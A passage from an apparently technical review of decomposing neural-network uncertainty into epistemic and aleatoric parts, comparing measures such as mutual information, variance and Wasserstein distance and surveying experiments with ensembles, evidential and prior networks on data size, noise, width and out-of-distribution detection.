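Besides the epistemic and aleatoric parts, the decomposition that Alamri and colleagues derive includes the divergence between the averaged prediction and the truth. Suppose that every network in an ensemble assigns a probability of 0.99 to "plastic bag" when the true probability is 0.01. The epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.08 bits, so an agent that relied on either would drive on without asking. The divergence is 6.5 bits, but the ensemble alone is not enough to compute it.

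### Why the parts may not add up

Wimmer and colleagues' last objection is to the assumption that total uncertainty is the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric parts. They argue that ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before a learner has seen any data. If the two measures have the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty. But the learner may be predicting a fair coin, whose true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. Ideal measures therefore cannot be additive if there is any noise (Proposition 5). On this view, total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise. One could also give up the common scale or require only that the total not exceed the sum of the parts.

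The entropy formulas do add up, and they avoid the contradiction by violating A2, since they already attribute 0.72 bits to noise before the first flip. Anyone who rejects A2 can accept this. In terms of regret, the parts add up by definition, because the learner's expected loss equals an informed forecaster's expected loss plus the learner's expected regret.

But the argument does expose a problem with the aleatoric estimate, which is an average over everything the learner considers possible. The true noise of an unflipped coin could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 bits is the average under a uniform belief about its bias. That would be the actual average noise of the coins in a bag known to contain every bias in equal numbers, but when the learner knows nothing about where the coin came from, the figure mostly reflects the choice of prior.

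Data correct the estimate only slowly. Suppose the coin has two heads and the learner, starting from the uniform belief, has seen ten heads in a row. Its belief is now Beta(11,1), and its total uncertainty is 0.41 bits. The formulas attribute 0.36 bits to noise and 0.05 to ignorance, but the coin always lands heads, so all of the uncertainty is ignorance. An agent that asked its mentor only when ignorance made up most of its uncertainty would not ask about this coin, even though a mentor who had looked at both sides could remove the uncertainty entirely.

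Because the two parts must sum to the total, a bound on the total also limits how large they can be together. With two classes the total is at most 1 bit, so an aleatoric estimate of 0.9 bits leaves at most 0.1 bits for epistemic uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) examines such constraints, prompted by repeated findings that the two estimates are strongly correlated in practice.

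### Whether there are only two kinds

A more basic objection is that no formula could be right because "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have no settled meaning. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used survey, distinguishes them by whether the uncertainty is reducible. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) replies that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

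Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a straight-line model fitted to a curved relationship, which leaves some error however much data there is. This error is aleatoric by one common definition, because no straight-line model can remove it, but epistemic by another, because a more flexible model would. Their other example, a chatbot that can ask the user what an ambiguous question meant, raises the same difficulty as the agent that can repeat its query to an unreliable service. They recommend defining an uncertainty estimate by the task it is for, while keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as loose labels.

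Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both the mutual information and the part that vanishes with more training data. In the proof, all the training data are flips of a fair coin, but the learner has to predict a second coin that has either two heads or two tails. Flips of the fair coin carry no information about the second coin, so the mutual information stays at 1 bit even after a million of them, whereas a single flip of the second coin would reduce it to zero.

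Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would remove. In practice the boundary between the two epistemic parts is gradual. If one training flip in a thousand came from the second coin, the learner would need about a thousand flips to see one from that coin. Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, but points out that people who validate a measure by checking that it shrinks as the training set grows rely on the narrower meaning.

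These examples show that the distinction is incomplete until one specifies what the learner can do to find out more. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that a loss, a learning method and a policy for gathering data are together enough to define the reducible and irreducible parts of uncertainty. They add that the infinite-data version is seldom useful, and that it makes more sense to estimate how much a limited amount of new data would help. For an agent that can defer to a mentor, the new data include the mentor's answers, so one question may remove uncertainty that no amount of further training on the old data would reduce.

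## Other measures proposed in place of mutual information

Several groups have kept the second-order distribution and replaced only the formula used to compute epistemic uncertainty from it. The table applies four of these replacements to the coin beliefs from the discussion of the axioms, where θ is again the probability of heads. The measure in the last column depends only on which values of θ are possible under a belief, not on how probable each one is.

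| Belief about θ | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Distance to a point mass | Pairwise divergence (bits) | Hartley measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | infinite | 1 |
| Uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.4 |
| Uniform on [0.45, 0.85] | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.4 |

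Variance, distance and the Hartley measure each give the same value to both intervals of width 0.4, whereas mutual information does not. But no measure in the table ranks the uniform belief above all the others.

### Variance, one label at a time

Variance needs numbers, and labels such as "bag" and "rock" are not numbers. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* gets around this by turning each label into a yes-or-no question. If Y_k is 1 when label k occurs and Θ_k is its unknown probability, then

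Var(Y_k) = E[Θ_k(1 − Θ_k)] + Var(Θ_k)

The left side is the total uncertainty about label k, and the terms on the right are its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Summing over the labels gives measures for the whole prediction. (A coin has two labels with equal variances, so its sum is twice the value in the table.)

The paper proves that these measures meet all of Wimmer and colleagues' axioms except the one that ranks the uniform belief highest in epistemic uncertainty. For total uncertainty, it proves only the weak version of the axiom about spreading, because total uncertainty depends only on the mean. The measures can't meet the axiom about the uniform belief because it is incompatible with the strict version of the spreading axiom. The paper also proves that mutual information meets the strict version, which corrects the group's earlier claim.

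Variance scores the uniform belief even lower when there are more classes. With K classes, the score is 1/(K + 1) of the maximum, which is a third for two classes and an eleventh for ten. Mutual information gives the uniform belief about a sixth of the maximum with ten classes, so the objection that it scores this belief too low applies more strongly to variance.

Another advantage of the label-wise view is that it shows which classes the epistemic uncertainty is about. Suppose half of an ensemble gives "bag", "rock" and "animal" the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other half gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The epistemic variances are 0.16, 0.16 and 0, so the agent should ask about bags and rocks. The paper's own example is a body scan with several tumours. The network had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor would need to label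 more examples of only those two classes.

### Distance to the nearest certain belief

Sale and colleagues measure how far one would have to move a belief to remove the uncertainty from it. They use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability one has to move and how far. Epistemic uncertainty is the distance to the nearest point mass. For a coin, this is the average distance between θ and its median, which is 0.25 for the uniform belief. Aleatoric uncertainty is the distance to the nearest belief that allows only coins with two heads or two tails, and total uncertainty is the distance to certainty about one outcome. With p_k for the probability of class k, the formulas are

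- total: 1 − max_k E[p_k]
- aleatoric: 1 − E[max_k p_k]
- epistemic: ½ min_q E[ Σ_k |p_k − q_k| ]

Each measure lies between 0 and (K − 1)/K, so the values are easy to compare. However, the aleatoric and epistemic parts no longer add up to the total. For the uniform belief on [0.45, 0.85], the total is 0.35, the aleatoric part is 0.344 and the epistemic part is 0.1. Wimmer and colleagues might welcome this, since they doubted that the parts should add up. But the epistemic part no longer measures how much learning the coin's exact bias would improve guesses. In this example, learning it would lower the rate of wrong guesses by only 0.006.

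Sale and colleagues prove that the measures satisfy their own list of criteria, though two of the criteria hold less well than the theorem suggests. Spreading a belief never lowers the epistemic part but doesn't always raise it. For example, if a belief is split equally between biases of 0.3 and 0.7, splitting the upper half equally between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves the epistemic part at 0.2. The list also includes additivity over independent outcomes, which entropy satisfies but the distance measure fails on the ordinary reading of that property. Two fair coins have a total uncertainty of 0.5 each, but the pair has four equally likely outcomes and a total of 0.75 rather than 1.

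### A measure for every loss

Mutual information is the expected regret under log loss, and variance is the expected regret under squared loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, and Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, independently generalise this to a whole family. Every strictly proper scoring rule corresponds to a strictly convex function G of the probabilities. If m is the mean of the belief, the expected regret is

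E[G(θ)] − G(m)

For a strictly convex function G, epistemic uncertainty can be measured by E[G(θ)] − G(E[θ]). This equals the mutual information when G(θ) = Σ_k θ_k log θ_k and the summed variance when G(θ) = Σ_k θ_k². Jensen's inequality shows which of several axioms this whole family of measures satisfies. Each measure is zero only for a point mass, and it rises whenever the belief spreads out around the same mean. No measure in the family can therefore rank the uniform belief highest, because that belief can be spread out further. Among the rules in the two papers, only squared error gives a measure that stays the same when a belief shifts without changing shape.

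The 0/1 loss is proper but not strictly proper. Its epistemic part is zero whenever all the candidates favour the same class, even if θ could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. This violates the axiom that only a point mass has zero epistemic uncertainty, but it makes sense for an agent that only has to name the more likely outcome.

With three or more classes, the choice of loss can also change how cases rank by total uncertainty. Entropy is higher for a mean prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) than for one of (0.5, 0.5, 0), at 1.37 bits against 1, but an agent that names the likeliest class is wrong 40 percent of the time on the first and 50 percent on the second. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that the best order for selective prediction is by expected loss, so the natural criterion is total uncertainty under the same loss used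 to score the answers. They add that researchers often use selective prediction to judge epistemic measures, although the task does not suit those measures.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Mutual information compares each candidate prediction with the average of all of them. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that this treats the average as the truth, although there may be no candidate that predicts it. In the "always or never" bet, the average is 0.5 and both candidates are certain. They compare the candidates with one another instead, drawing θ and θ′ independently from the belief:

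E[KL(θ ‖ θ′)] = E[KL(θ ‖ m)] + E[KL(m ‖ θ′)]

The first term on the right is the mutual information, so the pairwise measure is never smaller than the mutual information. The pairwise measure fails the axioms about location and the uniform belief. Schweighofer and colleagues reject the axiom about the uniform belief. They imagine a machine with a button that always lights the same lamp, either red or green, but nobody yet knows which. They argue that ignorance about the next light is greatest in this case, because it depends on how much the candidate predictions differ rather than how many there are.

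The measure is infinite for this machine, which they consider correct. Because it has no upper limit, it is sensitive in practice to tiny probabilities. If one network gives "rock" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the pairwise measure is 3.2 bits. With 0.999 and 0.001, it is 5.0 bits, while mutual information only rises from 0.92 to 0.99. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a bounded alternative that replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint. The bounded measure is 0.5 bits for the bet and 0.15 for the uniform belief.

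Hofman and colleagues interpret the pairwise measure as the regret of an agent that picks one candidate at random and predicts with it. An agent that can average its candidates has no reason to do this, because averaging gives a lower expected loss. The extra uncertainty is then the added loss from a poor way of predicting. Under squared error, the pairwise version is twice the ordinary one, so the two rank cases identically.

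### Sets without weights

Shaker and Hüllermeier discuss unweighted sets of distributions, which avoid one of the problems with the uniform belief. A belief that is uniform over θ is not uniform over θ², so it depends on which of the two is used to describe the problem. An unweighted set avoids this because it only says that θ can be anything from 0 to 1, which means that θ² can be too.

The generalised Hartley measure applies to such sets. If a coin's bias lies between a and b, heads has a probability of at least a and tails of at least 1 − b. The remaining b − a could belong to either outcome, and the measure for a coin is b − a bits. Complete ignorance therefore scores 1, the maximum. The set that contains only 0 and 1 also scores 1, because it has the same lower bounds. The weak version of the spreading axiom requires these two sets to tie.

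Extracting the noise from a set is harder. A common approach takes the highest entropy in the set as the total and subtracts the Hartley measure. For biases between 0.3 and 0.7, this leaves 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits of noise, which is less than the entropy of any coin in the set (at least 0.88 bits). Another approach takes the lowest entropy as the noise and calls the rest of the total epistemic. The epistemic part is then 0.12 bits for [0.3, 0.7] and 0.39 bits for [0.45, 0.85]. Both ranges are equally wide, so location affects this measure much more than it affects mutual information. Hofman and colleagues note that measures obtained by subtraction violate most of the desirable properties.

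One proposal is to report the noise as a range across the set of plausible models, which for an unflipped coin runs from 0 to 1 bit. The epistemic part is the largest divergence between any two models in the set, so a single stray network can determine the result. It also depends on the cutoff for counting a model as plausible. The learner needs a cutoff because even after ten heads and ten tails, every bias strictly between 0 and 1 is still possible.

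### How much the choice changes results

Changing the formula often makes little difference on the same networks. For an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, the label-wise paper reports areas under the ROC curve of 0.761 for variance and 0.760 for mutual information. The two measures' accuracy curves also almost coincide as the ensemble rejects more inputs. Hofman and colleagues found a similarly small gap between log loss (0.872) and squared error (0.868) on the same pair of datasets, but the 0/1 measure reached only 0.776. The 0/1 measure did best at choosing which examples to label next.

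The pairwise measure made a larger difference in some of Schweighofer and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With Monte Carlo dropout, it raised the score for detecting OOD images from 0.682 to 0.720. The largest gain, from 0.694 to 0.813, was on photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, with an ensemble whose members differed only in their last layer. But total uncertainty from the same ensemble already scored 0.819 with the old formula. With an ensemble of entirely separate networks, the pairwise measure scored slightly lower than mutual information on these photographs, at 0.880 against 0.890.

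The choice between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can matter more than the choice of formula. Kotelevskii and Panov trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and tested them on images of house numbers. Averaged over several formulas, the epistemic measures scored 74.0 percent and the aleatoric ones 84.9 percent. On blurred CIFAR-100 images, the epistemic measures scored higher, at 77.6 percent compared with 71.4 percent. Kotelevskii and Panov suggest that the estimates break down when an image belongs to none of the classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a picture of a pigeon, because the true class probabilities then have no clear meaning.

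For evidential networks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing*, start from the training process instead of from axioms. They show that minimising the outer log loss implicitly favours solutions like those of a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between classes. From this they derive the principle that an uncertainty measure is valid if it falls as examples approach the optimum of the training loss. Their measure, Margin-aware Predictive Uncertainty, captures the gap between the evidence for the target class and the evidence for the others. They report that it works well for OOD detection and for classification with rejection.

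This is a sensible way to find a score that fits the network, but it doesn't make the score a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A measure based only on the gap would be the same for an unflipped coin and one that has landed heads 99 times and tails 99 times, since the gap is zero for both. An optimum that doesn't depend on the amount of data is also a poor reference point for measuring ignorance.

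### When the distribution itself is wrong

All these measures take the second-order distribution as given. Hofman and colleagues state this as a limitation, and they leave evidential networks out of their experiments because of the proofs against them. Variance shows why no formula can fix the problem those proofs identify. For a Dirichlet distribution with pseudo-count S, the epistemic variance is the total variance divided by S + 1. At the optimum of the penalised log loss, S is the same for every familiar input. With two classes and λ = 0.1, S is 12, so the epistemic part is always one thirteenth of the total for these inputs. Epistemic variance therefore ranks them exactly as total variance does, however much data the network was trained on.

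Ensembles do not have a fixed pseudo-count, but when all their members make the same wrong prediction, variance, distance, pairwise divergence and the Hartley measure are all zero, as is mutual information.

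## Experiments that vary the data, the noise and the training settings

An epistemic estimate should fall as the training set grows, and an aleatoric estimate should depend only on the noise. Several groups have tested this by retraining networks while changing one factor at a time. In simulations they know the true outcome probabilities, so they can check whether an estimate is the right size, but these are usually toy problems with one input and one output. The true probabilities are unknown for photographs, so experiments on them can only show whether the estimates move in the right direction.

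### A hundred retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues estimated their reference distribution by retraining an ordinary network on each of 100 new datasets. This is rarely possible with real data, because there is usually only one dataset. Comparing an evidential network with this reference is fair only if it has the same architecture and optimiser as the ordinary networks.

In the main experiment by Jürgens and colleagues, x lies between 0 and 0.5 and the label is 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. The labels are so noisy that a network needs many of them to learn this simple curve. With 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they compared two bands around the curve: the middle 95 percent of the predictions from the 100 retrained networks, and the middle 95 percent of the Beta distribution from one evidential network.

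Without a penalty, the outer loss gave a very narrow band at every sample size. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the band, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data.

Sample size matters so little because the target is fixed. Where the true probability is 0.7, the optimum for λ = 0.01 is Beta(71,31), with a standard deviation of 0.045, whether there are 100 training examples or 1,000. If an ordinary network in effect averaged the labels of the nearest fifth of its examples, its prediction would vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for 100 examples and 0.03 for 1,000. The evidential band would therefore be less than half as wide as it should be with 100 examples and about 40 percent too wide with 1,000.

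To see whether another λ would help, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the evidential belief and the reference at 100 evenly spaced inputs, for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance was fairly high with and without nearby data, and it changed little with λ. This test is harsher than comparing the widths of the bands. The reference is centred on the average prediction over many datasets, while an evidential network is trained on one dataset and its belief is centred on the prediction it learns from that dataset. If the two centres differ by 0.1, the distance is at least 0.1 even when the width is exactly right.

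A further test trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different initial weights. This is the test in which the Beta parameters kept growing for 15,000 passes under the outer loss. The penalty slowed this growth a great deal. With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely from run to run, and the penalty reduced that variation too. The penalty therefore makes the estimates reproducible, but all 40 networks can produce the same band even when its width comes from λ.

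### Variation from the data and from the seed

The proofs about evidential losses do not apply to ensembles and Bayesian approximations, which do not use such losses. In another position paper, *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman compare these methods with the reference distribution and call current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete".

Their version of the reference adds a second source of randomness. A network's prediction depends on its data and also on its seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. The total variance has two parts:

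Var(prediction) = E_D[ Var_seed(prediction | D) ] + Var_D( E_seed[prediction | D] )

The first part is the variation between seeds when the data stay the same, and the second is the variation between datasets after averaging over seeds. All members of an ordinary ensemble train on the same dataset, so their disagreement can measure only the variation between seeds.

The true curve in the test problem is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), which oscillates more than seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and then declines smoothly. The noise has standard deviation x², so it is nearly absent on the left and large on the right. Only about 18 percent of the training points fall on the left. A good method should report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

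Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks for the reference, with ten seeds on each of 20 datasets. They then applied eight methods to single datasets. The table gives the average epistemic variance.

| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
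| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

(In a bootstrap ensemble, each member trains on its own random sample of the data. The last three methods approximate a Bayesian posterior over the weights.)

The estimates from the ensembles, dropout and the Gaussian process fell below the reference, but at 100 points the Laplace approximation exceeded it about a hundredfold and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about fiftyfold. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve, although they also write that the estimates of all the methods fall systematically below the reference. Deep evidential regression matched the reference at 500 points only because its estimate rose fourfold as the data increased, while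 the reference fell to a third of its initial value. An agent that used this estimate to decide when to ask for help would have asked more often after training on more data.

The data part that the ensemble misses probably does not explain its whole shortfall either. Jiménez and colleagues found that the seed part was larger than the data part at almost every input. If the seed part also makes up most of the average, an ensemble that measured it fully would score above 0.02 at 100 points, but theirs scored 0.007. The training settings may be partly responsible, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes, whereas the ensemble's settings were 50, 250 and 500 passes.

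A second experiment fits their explanation better. They split 1.2 million New York taxi trips, enough data to imitate fresh sampling, into 100 separate parts of about 12,000 trips each. They trained five networks on each part to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The published averages imply a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 comes from the seed. An ensemble trained on one percent of the data gave a variance of 0.0083, which is close to the variance from the seed and about two thirds of the total.

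Bootstrapping gave 0.0082, although one would expect it to recover the rest because its members are trained on different data. It can only resample trips already in the dataset, which Jiménez and colleagues name as a limit of the method.

### Systematic error that looks like noise

Networks can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all smooth over the same oscillation. Better data or a better model reduces this systematic error, or bias, so it is epistemic by the usual definition. But training more networks doesn't reveal it, because the reference distribution measures only how much their predictions vary.

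In regression the bias also has to go somewhere. A network that outputs a mean f̂ and a variance s² usually trains on the loss

(y − f̂)²/(2s²) + ½ log s²

If the true mean is f and the true noise variance is σ², the average of (y − f̂)² is σ² + (f − f̂)². Setting the slope in s² to zero gives the optimum:

s² = σ² + (f − f̂)²

The squared error of the predicted mean becomes part of the estimated noise. At x = 0.2 on the test curve, the true noise variance is 0.0016. If the network's predicted mean is off by 0.5 there, the estimated noise variance is 0.2516, more than 150 times the true value, and the epistemic part does not change. Training the mean first, as some methods do, helps only as far as it makes the mean more accurate.

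The ensemble behaved this way on the left of the curve, where its aleatoric estimate was high despite almost no noise and its epistemic estimate was low despite a clearly wrong fit. With 100 points, bias put its predictions off by 0.147 on average. The square of this error, about 0.022, is three times the ensemble's estimated epistemic variance. More data made the members agree more closely, but on the left their aleatoric estimate still included much of their error.

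Regularisation methods such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping keep a network from following its training data too closely, which lowers the variance and raises the bias. Strengthening them can therefore reduce the epistemic estimate while the predictions get further from the truth.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately on held-out data and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that one could reduce. The first recommendation is sound. The second fits their ensembles, but the Laplace and Hamiltonian results are far too high to be lower bounds on anything. For deference, the more useful consequence may be that the bias is still included in the total. An agent that asks only when its ensemble disagrees would pass over the left side of the curve, whereas one that looks at total variance would see a large number there. (This works only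 where there are training data to expose the error.)

### Sample size and λ on photographs

Shen and colleagues trained evidential classifiers on image datasets of different sizes and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant. Training used finite data and stopped early, so this result is good evidence that the fixed-target theorem applies in practice, not just in the ideal case.

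Shen and colleagues also trained 100 ordinary classifiers on random subsets of the data and fitted one evidential network to the spread of their predictions. In the same test, that network's mutual information fell steadily as the amount of data grew, so the flatness is not a fault of the measurement.

The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, both on images and on a toy problem with two-dimensional data. The theorem indicates how large this effect can be. If a photograph has ten possible classes and there is no doubt about the right one, its true noise is zero, while the maximum for ten classes is 3.3 bits. At the optimum, the aleatoric estimate for this photograph is 2.1 bits for λ = 0.1, 0.62 bits for λ = 0.01 and 0.013 bits for λ = 0.0001.

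Wimmer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ensembles and Laplace approximations. A Laplace approximation trains one network, fits a bell curve centered on its weights, and draws further networks from that curve. They used ten networks for each method and trained on between 1 and 100 percent of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They expected the epistemic estimate to start high and fall as the training data grew, and the aleatoric estimate to rise toward its true value.

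The epistemic estimates generally fell as the data increased. But except for the Laplace approximation on MNIST, they were already low with 1 percent of the data, when the networks performed poorly. In the other three cases, the aleatoric estimate also started high and then fell. The test images were the same throughout, so their true noise cannot have changed.

Exact Bayesian inference does the same thing when the labels are nearly free of noise. For the two-headed coin, the aleatoric estimate falls from 0.36 bits after ten heads to 0.07 after a hundred. The result therefore does not show that ensembles approximate Bayesian inference badly. However, an agent early in learning would still classify much of its ignorance as noise and have less reason to ask about it.

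### More noise in the data

To vary the noise, Wimmer and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, in one setting to 3 by 3 pixels. They also generated tabular data with four classes and moved the classes closer together or changed some of the labels at random. The aleatoric estimates rose as intended, but the epistemic estimates stayed very low and almost constant, even where accuracy fell sharply. The exception was again the Laplace approximation on MNIST. Its epistemic estimate rose at the lowest resolutions, while its aleatoric estimate remained small and fell when the resolution was reduced from 10 to 5 percent of the original.

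Wimmer and colleagues expected some rise in epistemic uncertainty, because noisier data make the boundary between classes harder to learn. The low estimates do not necessarily count against the ensembles, because a network trained on tens of thousands of 3-by-3 images may have learned nearly all that can be learned about the labels from such images. Its accuracy would then be poor, but its epistemic uncertainty would rightly be low. Checking this would require the true label probabilities for the blurred images, which nobody has.

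A test with artificial rectangles raises the same difficulty. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell upright rectangles from wide ones, using examples with clearly different side lengths, and then tested them on rectangles increasingly close to square. The ensemble classified most of the growing uncertainty as aleatoric, as they had expected, while the Laplace approximation classified it as epistemic. But a nearly square rectangle is still either taller or wider, so its label is not random, and the training data contained no such rectangles. On that reading, the Laplace approximation gave the better estimate.

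Without true values to compare against, researchers often score epistemic estimates on a practical task. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) finds that different tasks rank the same methods differently, so these scores don't settle which method is best.

### Wider networks that disagree less

Wimmer and colleagues noticed that an ensemble's aleatoric estimate dropped considerably when they increased the capacity of its member networks. Greater capacity should instead raise the epistemic estimate. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, by Bengs and colleagues, notes that a more flexible learner can fit the same data in more ways, so it should be less sure which fit is right.

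Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, measured mutual information for many combinations of network width and training-set size. They used networks with two hidden layers, either in ensembles of ten or with 30 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was lowest for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. They call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

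Fellaji and Pennerath found a related problem in an ensemble of ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With more than a thousand training images, mutual information fell as the data grew, and it was higher for images that the ensemble misclassified. Below a thousand, it rose with more data and no longer separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open. One possible cause is undertraining. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, fewer images mean fewer updates, so the networks may all have stayed close to giving the ten classes equal probability. They would then agree because none of them had learned much. Mutual information was therefore least informative with small training sets, when an agent most needs to ask for help.

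Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation for the effect of width. It starts from a case that can be calculated exactly, in which half of all trained networks give "rock" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The mutual information between single networks is again 0.53 bits. The networks are then averaged in random pairs, and each pair is treated as one model. Half of the pairs contain one network of each kind and predict 0.5, so the mutual information between pairs is only 0.27 bits. It is 0.13 bits for groups of four and 0.03 for groups of sixteen. The networks disagree as much as before, but the disagreement is now inside the groups, so comparing groups does not reveal it.

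Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them shrank. The same happened with random forests, which do not use neural networks.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network resembles such a group, because each layer averages over many units. In a test on MNIST, ensembles of wider networks had lower mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images, at similar accuracy. They were slightly better at telling the two kinds of image apart, so mutual information remained useful for ranking images even though its values fell. Kirsch then searched a single wide network for ten different sub-networks that each classified the training digits well. These sub-networks disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

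This fits the hypothesis, but the search favoured sub-networks that used different weights, so it may have created some of the disagreement it found. Kirsch says that the result does not prove the mechanism. Splitting large pretrained image classifiers into parts improved the ranking of correct and incorrect answers in some cases and worsened calibration in others.

A lower estimate of epistemic uncertainty for a wider network can be correct. On CIFAR-10, the wider networks in Fellaji and Pennerath's experiment were also more accurate, so they may have had less left to learn. This explanation is weaker for Kirsch's MNIST test, where accuracy barely changed.

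In theory, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same predictions from any random start. The seed then adds no variance, so an ensemble trained on one dataset shows no epistemic uncertainty. Its predictions would still change if it were trained on a fresh dataset, but an ordinary ensemble cannot measure that variance at any width. Real networks are far from this limit, but the MNIST results trend toward it. An agent that requests help when mutual information exceeds a fixed threshold could do so less often after its engineers switch to wider networks trained on the same data, even if its decisions are no better.

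## Out-of-distribution detection and training on out-of-distribution examples

Most of the evidence offered for evidential networks comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The usual score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), depends only on how the uncertainties rank OOD inputs against ordinary ones. Suppose three ordinary images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three OOD images have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. If each ordinary image is paired with each OOD image, the OOD image has the higher uncertainty in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89 percent. Multiplying all six uncertainties by a thousand would not change the AUROC.

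### How prior networks learn from OOD examples

A prior network trains on both ordinary and OOD examples. For an ordinary image, the target is a Dirichlet with a parameter of β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. Malinin and Gales suggest a β of about 100, which puts a sharp peak at the correct class. For an OOD image, the target is a flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1. The loss is the mismatch with the target on ordinary data plus a weighted mismatch on OOD data.

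The original loss measures mismatch with the forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ network), and the revised loss uses the reverse, KL(network ‖ target). When labels are noisy, the two lead to very different beliefs. Take a familiar input whose label is heads half the time and tails half the time, with β = 100. Half of its targets are Beta(101,1) and half are Beta(1,101). Leaving out constants, the average losses are

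- forward: KL( ½ Beta(101,1) + ½ Beta(1,101) ‖ network )
- reverse: KL( network ‖ Beta(51,51) )

The forward divergence is large if the network gives little density to a region where the target has a lot, so the network has to cover both ends. The best Beta distribution is about Beta(0.21, 0.21), which is highest near 0 and 1 but also covers everything in between. With more classes, the belief spreads over the whole simplex (the set of all possible class probabilities) in the same way.

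The reverse divergence is large if the network puts density where a target has almost none. Averaging it over the labels amounts to multiplying the target densities instead of adding them, and the product has a single peak at 0.5.

| Belief | Pseudo-count | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy familiar input, forward KL | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Noisy familiar input, reverse KL | 102 | 0.007 |
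| Target for OOD inputs | 2 | 0.28 |

With the forward loss, the network therefore assigns more epistemic uncertainty to a familiar noisy input than to inputs it learned to treat as unfamiliar. Malinin and Gales saw this on synthetic data with three overlapping classes. Mutual information from the forward-KL network was higher on the class boundaries than outside the data, while mutual information from the reverse-KL network was correctly higher outside the data.

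The same effect probably explains why mutual information failed on the noisy digits while a measure of flatness succeeded. A belief with its density concentrated in the corners has high mutual information, but the measure of flatness is highest for the flat belief.

### What the supplied examples leave open

The reverse-KL networks did well on most of the tests. Malinin and Gales trained one network on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, and another on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the OOD data. The table gives the AUROC of mutual information, in percent, on test data from other sources.

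| Ordinary data | OOD test data | Prior network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
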